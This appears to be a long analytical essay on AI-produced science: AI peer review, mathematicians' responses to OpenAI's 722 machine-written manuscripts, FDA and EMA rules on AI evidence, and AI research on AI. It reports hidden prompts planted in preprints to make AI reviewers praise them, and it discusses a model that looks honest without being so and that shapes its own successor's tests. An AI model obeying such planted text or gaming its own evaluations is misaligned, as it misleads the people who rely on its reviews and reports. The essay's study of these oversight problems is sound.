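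Many reviewers have responded by giving the work to AI. Pangram, which sells software that detects AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. ICML let some reviewers use language models and had others agree not to. It then hid instructions in the submitted files that would make a language model insert particular phrases into a review. In March 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers because a reviewer connected with each paper had broken the agreement.

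AI has also made weak papers harder to recognise. Kusumegi and colleagues found that sophisticated writing used to go with better papers, but that among papers written with AI it went with worse ones. Editors can no longer use clumsy prose to decide which manuscripts to read last. Mathematics journals have the same trouble with proofs, and Scientific American reports that their editors are receiving more AI-written ones than they can vet. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that wrong drafts are easy to produce and that later results may build on them.

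### Trials of AI reviewers

The largest trial of AI peer review so far took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. Every paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human ones. The AI gave no score or recommendation. Joydeep Biswas and colleagues reported that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on technical accuracy and on suggestions for research.

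That is an impressive result for a job that normally takes thousands of people several weeks. But the survey measured what people thought of the reviews, and an author may be a poor judge of whether a reviewer has missed something. Every paper received an AI review, so the trial had no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

ICLR had run a randomised trial a year earlier in which AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers. A system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons people usually preferred the revised versions. The trial found no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted.

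Jimenez and colleagues report that EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology, used the system ReviewerToo to study the quality of AI-assisted reviews. Its developers had tested it on 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR, where it predicted ICLR's decisions with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The comparison slightly favours people, since their reviews had influenced the decisions. Accuracy here also means agreement with committees, which the NeurIPS evidence suggests often disagree with one another, so a system could match their decisions closely and still miss most of the errors in papers.

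AI reviewers can be manipulated too. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. Conferences can remove hidden text, but authors could also run their drafts through the same reviewing system until it finds no more problems. Some would fix real mistakes this way, but others would learn which mistakes the system fails to detect.

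### Rebuilding review around verification

Jimenez and colleagues argue that scientific institutions need rebuilding for work that AI produces. They suggest that a paper could carry a machine-readable record of where AI contributed, together with code that lets others rerun the analysis. Software could check the code, data, statistics and citations, while referees judge the ideas. Funders could pay for replications and for independent versions of important analyses. Jimenez and colleagues present these as open problems and admit that nobody yet knows how trustworthy automated checks would be.

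Checking citations is the easiest place to start, because software can look up whether a reference exists. Arxiv announced in 2026 that it would penalise authors who submit invented references. Rerunning code also takes little effort, but it is a weaker test than it seems, because a mistake in the analysis will usually produce the same wrong number again. Someone who knows the experiment usually has to judge whether the analysis was right for the question.

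If two referees each spent 40 hours on every one of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, the reviews would take 57,760 hours, or about 29 years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $5.8 million. OpenAI could afford this, since the computing for its Navier–Stokes proof would cost $22.5 million at the prices it charges customers, according to Mint. Finding the referees would be harder. For some of these papers, only a few dozen people in the world may know the subject well enough, and they have their own teaching and research to do.

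A company that paid for peer review could influence the outcome, since it would have a reason to choose friendly referees, and those who depended on its fees might hesitate to criticize its work. Having an independent body choose the referees and pay them with the company's money would solve most of this problem, but it would not increase the number of experts.

Some readers may be able to do without full review. A mathematician who wants to use one result can check that one, and perhaps nobody will need the other 721. Much of science already works this way, since many papers attract few readers. This approach suits results that people use one at a time, but it is dangerous when a drug company or another AI system uses the whole collection as if somebody else had checked it.

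### Four responses from mathematicians

Mathematicians organised earlier and more publicly than most scientists. On 2 June 2026, 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference the previous September. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use in a separate section of each paper, to look for earlier work that an AI may have drawn on, and to say so when they cannot trace it. Responsibility for correctness would remain "exclusively with the human authors". The declaration also asks professional societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to consider requiring a human description of the central arguments in an AI-generated proof. It calls for regulation and for public laboratories independent of industry. The International Mathematical Union, the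 field's main global body, endorsed the declaration.

The next response came three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, when Tao (2026) published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed. They argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value them because solving one has usually required a new idea. If machines produce answers without the ideas, they write, solving problems "may turn the tool against the primary goal". The letter contains no specific rules. Over 7,000 people had signed it within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

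A childhood story from a medallist who did not sign the letter illustrates what its signatories fear losing. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's last theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64), took the differences (7, 19, 37), then the differences of those (12, 18), and then of those (6). He noticed that repeating this with nth powers always ends in n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He failed to prove the theorem but discovered something true by himself, which he would not have done by looking up the answer.

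According to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), OpenAI asked some of its members about creating an advisory board, and they chose to form an independent group instead. AGMAI has nine members, including Gowers and Martin Hairer, who did sign the letter. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that members take no money and can say what they like in public, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

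On 29 September, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after more than 600 mathematicians had answered a survey. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then sets out what they should do if they continue. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, they should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody understands it, the company should search the literature for related ideas, have the paper rewritten in a conventional style, verify it formally where possible, and pay people to work out what it means. Independent nonprofits would decide how to spend the money.

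OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. Within two days the Association for Human Mathematics, a US professional body, urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. According to The Indian Express, the association said nobody had asked for the work and called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish mathematical writing produced by AI.

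### Where they disagree

These groups all want people to understand mathematics, but they disagree about what to do with a proof that nobody understands. The Leiden group would keep it out of the ordinary literature until human authors took responsibility for it. AGMAI would have the company release it promptly, with as much supporting information as possible, and help people understand it later. AGMAI's approach is better for a result that already exists, because other mathematicians might otherwise spend years on a problem that a company has secretly solved. One worry is that it also makes it easier for companies to produce more such results.

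AGMAI and the association also disagree about whether to cooperate with AI companies, which AGMAI advises and the association boycotts. The Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry produced in October, recommends lasting partnerships with these companies, but also recommends preserving ways for mathematicians to contribute without AI.

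The Harvard report proposes the largest changes to what earns credit. It suggests that universities place less value on being first to prove a theorem, particularly when an AI tool could produce the proof with little effort, and give more credit for clear explanations, good questions, formal libraries and partial progress. Turning a verified machine proof into readable mathematics would count as a separate contribution. These changes would give some experts a reason to do the checking that nobody is now paid or promoted for. That work would also take time from their own research, and the report acknowledges that the changes may increase the burden on faculty.

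### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI made some concessions. In the week of the letter it withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology, and on 21 September it announced that it would consult AGMAI. According to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite*, the company acknowledged that the criticism showed that AI companies need to engage thoughtfully with mathematicians. But the group would not advise on the pace of the company's internal work.

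*OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* (Business Standard) reports that OpenAI used the group's advice for the October release. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Engadget) and *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (The Free Press Journal) give enough detail to compare the two. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) adds figures on formal verification.

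| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on proprietary models | Released results from an unreleased model |
| The prompts used | Did not publish them (Engadget) |
| A summary of the reasoning behind each result | Published summaries for 10 of 372 groups of results (The Free Press Journal) |
| Time and computing cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
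| The number of similar problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used a GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Formal verification as far as possible | Formalised about 42% of the main results (Techno-Science) |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

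The number of attempts matters most for the proofs that Lean has not checked. Suppose that 3,600 of the 4,000 attempts failed, and that 2% of those failures produced a wrong proof that passed OpenAI's screening. The release would then include 72 wrong results. On 7 October, a day after publication, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. This shows that publication can work quickly as a check, but also that mathematicians were finishing the checking for the company.

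Consulting an advisory group can look like passing peer review. Engadget reported that AGMAI had confirmed the results, but according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its involvement did not validate them. Hairer had predicted that companies would try to use the group's words for public relations. The mistake here may have been the reporter's, but the company still benefited.

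The association accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's statement. This is partly fair. OpenAI ignored the statement's opening request but followed some of the advice in its three principles, which concern prompt release, support for human understanding, and leaving that work under the community's direction.

### Whether academics may set the terms

The Economist suspected self-interest behind some of the anger, asking in *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (carried by Hindustan Times) whether the mathematicians are "talking their own book". The article compares their fears to earlier worries about ball-point pens and calculators, and says it is hard to argue that extra knowledge leaves humanity worse off. But it takes seriously the possibility that people's skills will decline if machines do the thinking.

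A broader objection is that academics have no special right to control how knowledge is produced. Nobody needs a university post to prove a theorem, and professional bodies have an interest in protecting their members' status. This is a good argument against demanding that companies stop solving problems. If the work were on a disease instead of fluid flow, patients could die while a profession decided how to handle the answer.

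Most of what the mathematicians ask for would not stop a company from publishing. A company may publish whatever it likes, but it has no right to a referee's time, a place in a journal or a professor's help in explaining its proofs, and the people who supply these may set conditions. Even the association's boycott relies only on the ordinary freedom to refuse work. The mathematicians' request for a company's prompts and failures would also add to knowledge, since outsiders need both to judge what the model can do.

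Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that standards of proof have always changed. In a response published in Proofs and Prompts, he points to the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages that no individual has fully absorbed. A community might interpret machine proofs in the same way. The history of that theorem is less reassuring than he implies. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one long part was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with a proof of more than 1,200 pages, published in 2004. Mathematicians could find and repair the gap because some of them understood that part well enough to know what was missing.

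### Answering for a result nobody understands

Major publishers now agree that an AI system cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility. They differ over what authors must disclose. Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, asks authors to describe their use of language models but exempts copy-editing. The journal Science banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and began to allow it with disclosure later that year. ICLR's rules for 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model and let the organisers reject papers that broke the rule. Jimenez and colleagues point out that such rules depend on honesty, since editors cannot reliably tell who has broken them.

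The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which it explains as making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. An author should also know which colleague is responsible for each part. A doctor can therefore sign a paper whose statistics she doesn't follow if she can send questions to the statistician. She has nobody to send them to if an AI system did the statistics and no human author can follow them.

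A 2020 case shows how little an author's signature may be worth when the author cannot check the data. The Lancet published a study of 96,000 patients which suggested that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, was harming people with Covid-19. The data came from a company, Surgisphere, and only its founder, one of the four authors, had access to them. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug within days. When outsiders asked questions, Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data for an independent audit, and the other three authors retracted the paper because they could no longer vouch for it. They answered for the result by withdrawing it and suffering the embarrassment, but they could not have defended it, and it had already affected a trial.

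In mathematics it is easier to answer for a result without understanding it. Levent Alpöge had not mastered the mathematics around his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but he could still defend the theorem by pointing to the Lean check. He would have had more trouble if a critic had asked which earlier papers the proof drew on or whether its methods would solve other problems, because Lean does not check either of those things.

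The Harvard report says that a paper's authors should together understand it "at a granular level", unless the paper sets out who did what, and that formal checking does not replace this responsibility. This rule is sensible for papers that people present as their own mathematics. If it applied to every paper, it would exclude many true and useful machine-made results, which people might then publish with less information or not at all.

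Letting someone vouch for only part of a result would be more accurate. A company could guarantee that the formal statement is right, promise to correct errors and list the literature it searched, without claiming that anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who later explained the proof could sign the explanation, and readers would know who had promised what. In medicine and biology, where no software can certify the conclusion, the person who signs would also need to understand the result well enough to know which experiment could prove it wrong.

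## Regulators, AI companies and control over the direction of research

Public bodies often have to act on findings that nobody can fully explain. Drug regulators have the most experience with this. They need to know whether a medicine helps patients and what harm it does, and they can learn most of that without knowing how the medicine works.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Since 1962, the law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not an explanation of how. If nobody knows the mechanism, as with metformin, paracetamol and several other common drugs, the FDA requires the company to say so on the prescription label. An AI-designed drug that beats a placebo therefore meets the same standard as one designed by a chemist.

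Trials leave gaps, however. If n patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the highest rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A trial that finds no harm in 3,000 patients cannot rule out a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. Someone who understands the drug has a better idea of which rare harms to look for.

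Regulators also have to decide whether a drug can be given to a person for the first time. They depend most on an explanation of how the drug works at this stage, because they have no human data. In 2006 six volunteers in London took TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and all six suffered organ failure. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large. Researchers later found that some human immune cells carry the molecule that TGN1412 binds to, while the same cells in those monkeys do not.

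### What the FDA wants to know about AI evidence

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used in drug discovery. In effect, it draws a line between discovery and justification. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA's Tala Fakhouri said that a company need not tell the agency it used AI to predict how a protein folds, but that the FDA will want to know if AI produced the measurement used to judge a drug in a trial. She admitted that there are significant grey areas in between.

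The draft sets out seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

Risk here depends on the model's influence, meaning how much the answer relies on it compared with other evidence, and on how much harm a wrong decision could do. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The risk is high because the choice would depend only on the model and a mistake could kill someone.

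In the other example, a model inspects images of vials to see whether each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. Wrong volumes could lead to wrong doses, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. The independent measurement reduces the risk without requiring anyone to understand the model better.

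The hospital example is harder to fix. If 40 participants in earlier trials had the reaction and the model flagged all 40, it could still miss about 7% of such people, by the formula above. The company would need many more cases to show that the model does better, and that would mean more people having the reaction.

The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. It addresses this with "methodological transparency", which means describing the model's inputs, structure and parameters and the data used to train it. For a large neural network, a reviewer would learn from this how engineers built the model but not why it sent a particular participant home. The agency took the outline of its approach from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, whose equations a reviewer can at least read. With a neural network, the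 reviewer has to rely much more on the test patients being similar to future patients.

The FDA's guidance will not be binding even when it is final, and Drug Discovery News still listed it as a draft in July 2026. That month, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the FDA's drug centre had added a document on AI software in manufacturing and clinical studies to a list of 85 it hoped to issue. Staff changes may slow this work. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) notes that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left, although the acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. By November, the FDA (2026) had started to call AI "super intelligence", as a presidential order requires.

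The FDA also uses AI itself. Bilodeau describes Elsa, a language model that helps staff to write and summarise reports. If a company's AI drafts an application and the agency's AI condenses it, human reviewers may never see a weakness that both models miss. The agency has already dealt with a company that relied too much on AI. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) reports that a manufacturer used AI to write its product specifications and production procedures. When inspectors found gaps, its representatives reportedly said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them. The FDA sent the company a warning letter in April 2026.

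### What Europe asks

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) goes further than the FDA on opacity. In a 2024 paper, it said it prefers models that people can interpret, but accepts an opaque one if the developer shows that interpretable models perform worse. It also expects developers to freeze a model before using it on the results of a late-stage trial, so that nobody can adjust it to make the drug look good.

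In March 2025 the EMA endorsed an AI tool for use in drug trials for the first time. The tool, AIM-NASH, helps a pathologist score liver biopsies from patients with a form of fatty liver disease. Trials usually rely on three pathologists, who often disagree, and the tool's scores vary less. Consistent scores can still be wrong, but in this case a pathologist can look at the same slide and overrule the tool.

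In January 2026 the EMA and FDA published ten joint principles. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists them, including a clear context of use, documented data and performance tests in proportion to risk. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) notes that they are voluntary and apply from early research onwards, whereas the FDA's draft starts after discovery. The principles are too general to settle a dispute about any particular model, but a company that works in both markets can at least use the same terms with both agencies.

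### Models in place of animals, and tests in place of rules

The FDA is also starting to allow for computer models where it used to expect animal studies. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies with "nonclinical" studies, a term that includes computer modelling and tests on human cells. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the rule imposes no new requirements and will take effect in February 2027 unless serious objections lead the FDA to withdraw it.

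According to a draft from March 2026, a developer who wants such a method to be trusted should identify the decision it supports and show that it reflects the relevant human biology and is reliable and adequate for that purpose. The National Law Review adds that a method can count as evidence without formal validation. The TGN1412 case supports the FDA's interest in human biology, since the results in monkeys were misleading. But a network trained mainly on animal results could make equally misleading predictions, and nobody would find the missing molecule by reading its weights. The FDA also thinks animal tests may still matter where a drug does harm through several organs at once.

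Medical devices that run on generative AI are also hard to evaluate, because nobody can test every question a user might ask. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a discussion paper from August in which the FDA considers examining these devices somewhat as hospitals examine doctors, with tests of knowledge, safety and communication followed by a trial in realistic conditions. The agency might also accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

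The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks. An examination tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who pass usually have the ordinary abilities it doesn't test. An AI system can answer the hard questions but fail at something no doctor would get wrong. Monitoring would catch some of these failures, but only after they had occurred in patients' care.

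### Gold Standard Science and the Genesis Mission

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which sets nine criteria for the science that US federal agencies conduct and use. The criteria also apply to AI-generated findings, although the order is not about AI.

| Criterion | How an opaque model would fare |
|---|---|
| Reproducible | Well if others can run the same version, badly if its owner has withdrawn it |
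| Transparent | Partly, since a laboratory can publish the weights and data but not readable reasons |
| Communicative of error and uncertainty | Well on familiar kinds of case, poorly on new ones |
| Collaborative and interdisciplinary | No worse than any other tool |
| Skeptical of its findings and assumptions | Poorly, unless someone else supplies the criticism |
| Structured for falsifiability of hypotheses | Well for its predictions, poorly for assumptions nobody can state |
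| Subject to unbiased peer review | Reviewers can judge its tests but not its reasoning |
| Accepting of negative results | Well only if its developers report what it failed to do |
| Without conflicts of interest | Badly when the company that sells the model also announces the finding |

An opaque model would do best on falsifiability, the criterion closest to Popper's ideas, because its forecasts can be publicly shown to be wrong. Its worst results would be due as much to its ownership as to its opacity. A model that a university had published in full would pass several tests that an equally opaque commercial model would fail.

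The order also tells agencies to publish the models behind influential findings, but only models in their possession. An agency that queried a model on a company's servers might have nothing to publish. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, mainly because it lets political appointees decide who has broken the rules. Because criteria such as transparency are vague, an appointee could reject an AI finding he disliked and accept an equally opaque one that suited him.

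Six months later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to train scientific models on federal data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. His order also calls for a review of robotic laboratories. Asimov Press sees the mission as a sign that governments now treat AI-led science as a long-term priority.

The two orders do not contradict each other, since the first doesn't forbid opaque models. But an agency that follows both will have to decide what an AI agent's finding needs before officials may act on it. The best available answer is the drug regulators' approach of matching the evidence required to the risk. The government does keep one important decision in the Genesis Mission, because the energy secretary had to list at least 20 challenges for it to work on. Asimov Press warns of a different failure, in which discoveries pile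 up unused because no laboratory, clinic or regulator can interpret them. It proposes building systems solely to explain AI findings to people, rather than slowing discovery.

European guidance focuses on researchers' conduct. The European Commission published guidelines on generative AI in research in 2024, and Heidari and Mohseni cite a fourth edition from October 2026. The first edition advised researchers to take full responsibility for what they publish, disclose substantial use of AI, and avoid relying on it when reviewing others' papers and proposals. Heidari and Mohseni observe that such guidance mostly records where scientists used AI and offers less advice on where they should use it. The European Union's AI Act adds little because it exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

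### When AI helps to build its successor

Research on AI itself is the hardest case for oversight, because the AI system doing the research helps to build its successor. Google DeepMind described an early, harmless example in 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to computer code, tests them automatically and keeps the best. One change made a calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the overall training time by about 1%. Engineers could check the change without trusting AlphaEvolve by running both versions of the code, comparing the answers and timing them.

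Much of AI research has no test as simple as measuring speed. Researchers cannot check whether a model is honest by timing it, and a model that has learned to look honest may score as well as one that is honest. Automation will tend to speed up work on AI's capabilities before work on its safety, because capability is easier to score. In the 2026 shadow evaluations, agents managed the engineering but not the research, which fits this pattern.

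An AI system that works on its successor might write the training data, the tests and the summary that its developers read, whereas a drug cannot influence its own trial. If the system has a fault that its tests also miss, the successor can inherit the fault and still get a good report. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the tests to people or systems that had no part in the training, and by hiding the tests from the system whose work they check. These precautions slow development somewhat, because the system with the most information about the new model can no longer examine it alone.

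A company's estimate of how much of its research AI performs depends heavily on how it defines that share. An AI system may write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person invented. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it goes only about 1.7 times as fast. "Leading" a project is even vaguer, because it could mean choosing the goal or carrying it out without help.

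Researchers' own impressions are unreliable too. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on a randomly chosen subset of 246 tasks. They took 19% longer on the tasks with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved much since, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. But the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a reason for outsiders to check any company's figures about itself, particularly if the company used its own AI to calculate them.

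### Who chooses the questions

Private companies own most of the strongest systems, so they increasingly choose what science gets done with them. The Economist's editorial, in Infobae's version, argues that AI companies invest in science largely because solving hard problems may make their models better at everything else. If so, a company will prefer problems that have clear answers and can be used to train a model, such as famous mathematical conjectures, over a slow study of why patients stop taking their tablets.

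Drug companies have long neglected diseases of poor people because the patients cannot pay, and governments and charities have filled some of the gap by funding other laboratories. Governments and charities could do the same with AI only if those laboratories can use good enough systems. A university group with an older model might spend three years on a question that a company could answer in a week, without knowing whether the company has already answered it. The physicists who held back the Yang–Mills text for several weeks showed that a few people can control access even to a widely publicized result.

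Heidari and Mohseni would have the public and its institutions set the goals of research, and leave researchers to judge hypotheses and methods. They concede that the line between these roles is blurred, because deciding how much evidence is enough partly means deciding which mistakes matter. They also concede that companies are not bound by the norms of the scientific community in the way its members are. Even a company that never refused a question would have some influence, since its design choices make certain questions easier to ask.

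Some secrecy is justified, because a finding that helps prevent a disease may also help someone cause one. In 2011 two groups of virologists made versions of the H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then supported publication after reviewing revised papers. People still argue about whether the board was right, but they know who decided and why. A company that finds something similar with a private model can decide whether to publish it without telling anyone that it is making that decision.

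The danger of AI is only one of The Economist's reasons for keeping people in charge of AI-led science. According to Infobae, the magazine's writers also suggest that a society that simply asked its machines what to do would turn its people into pets.

### What each remedy would cost

Any check can delay something useful. If a drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, about 100 more people die for each month it is delayed. Delay can also save lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, very few of them American.

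Delaying a drug does much more harm after human trials than before them, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If a drug would save 100 lives a month, a month's delay after trials have shown that it works loses 100 lives. The same delay before trials, when the drug has a one-in-ten chance of working, loses ten on average. This supports explaining AI-designed drugs after approval rather than making patients wait for an explanation. It also means that delays for extra scrutiny do the least harm early on, when regulators know least about what a drug might do to people.

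Public computing would widen access without causing much delay. Heidari and Mohseni favour open or publicly governed models for science, so that the scientific community could hold someone accountable for how the models work. The main cost of a public system is money that could have paid for experiments, and the system would probably lag behind the best private ones. It could still support research on neglected questions, but it would do little about dangerous findings, which an open model makes available to everyone.

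Outside auditors need not delay research if they work inside the company while it is under way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Evaluators embedded in an AI company would therefore need an outside employer, access to models before release, and the right to publish unfavorable findings. If they can only advise, they will place almost no burden on the company but may also achieve almost nothing.

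Staged release gives a new system or a sensitive result to a small group first. This allows time to find mistakes and prepare defences, but everyone else has to wait. The first users gain an advantage over their rivals, so it matters who picks them. A public panel could choose them by the importance of their research questions, whereas a company has reasons to prefer large customers and friendly laboratories.

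Requiring a person to approve every experiment may be the least effective form of oversight, although it sounds the safest. If a system proposes 200 experiments a day, someone who works eight hours has less than two and a half minutes for each and will soon approve them all. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) similarly argue in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* that the difficulty is keeping people meaningfully engaged with opaque systems, not just present. Heidari and Mohseni would make a named researcher accountable for each research question, require that person to give reasons for it, and give them real authority to reject what the AI proposes. They would keep this rule even in an emergency.

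A laboratory could make approval manageable by grading risk as the FDA does. It could let an AI system run cheap, reversible experiments without prior approval and report them afterwards, and save its reviewers' time for experiments that involve patients, dangerous organisms or the training of a new AI system. Somebody would also have to review the routine experiments together from time to time, because a series of steps can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless.
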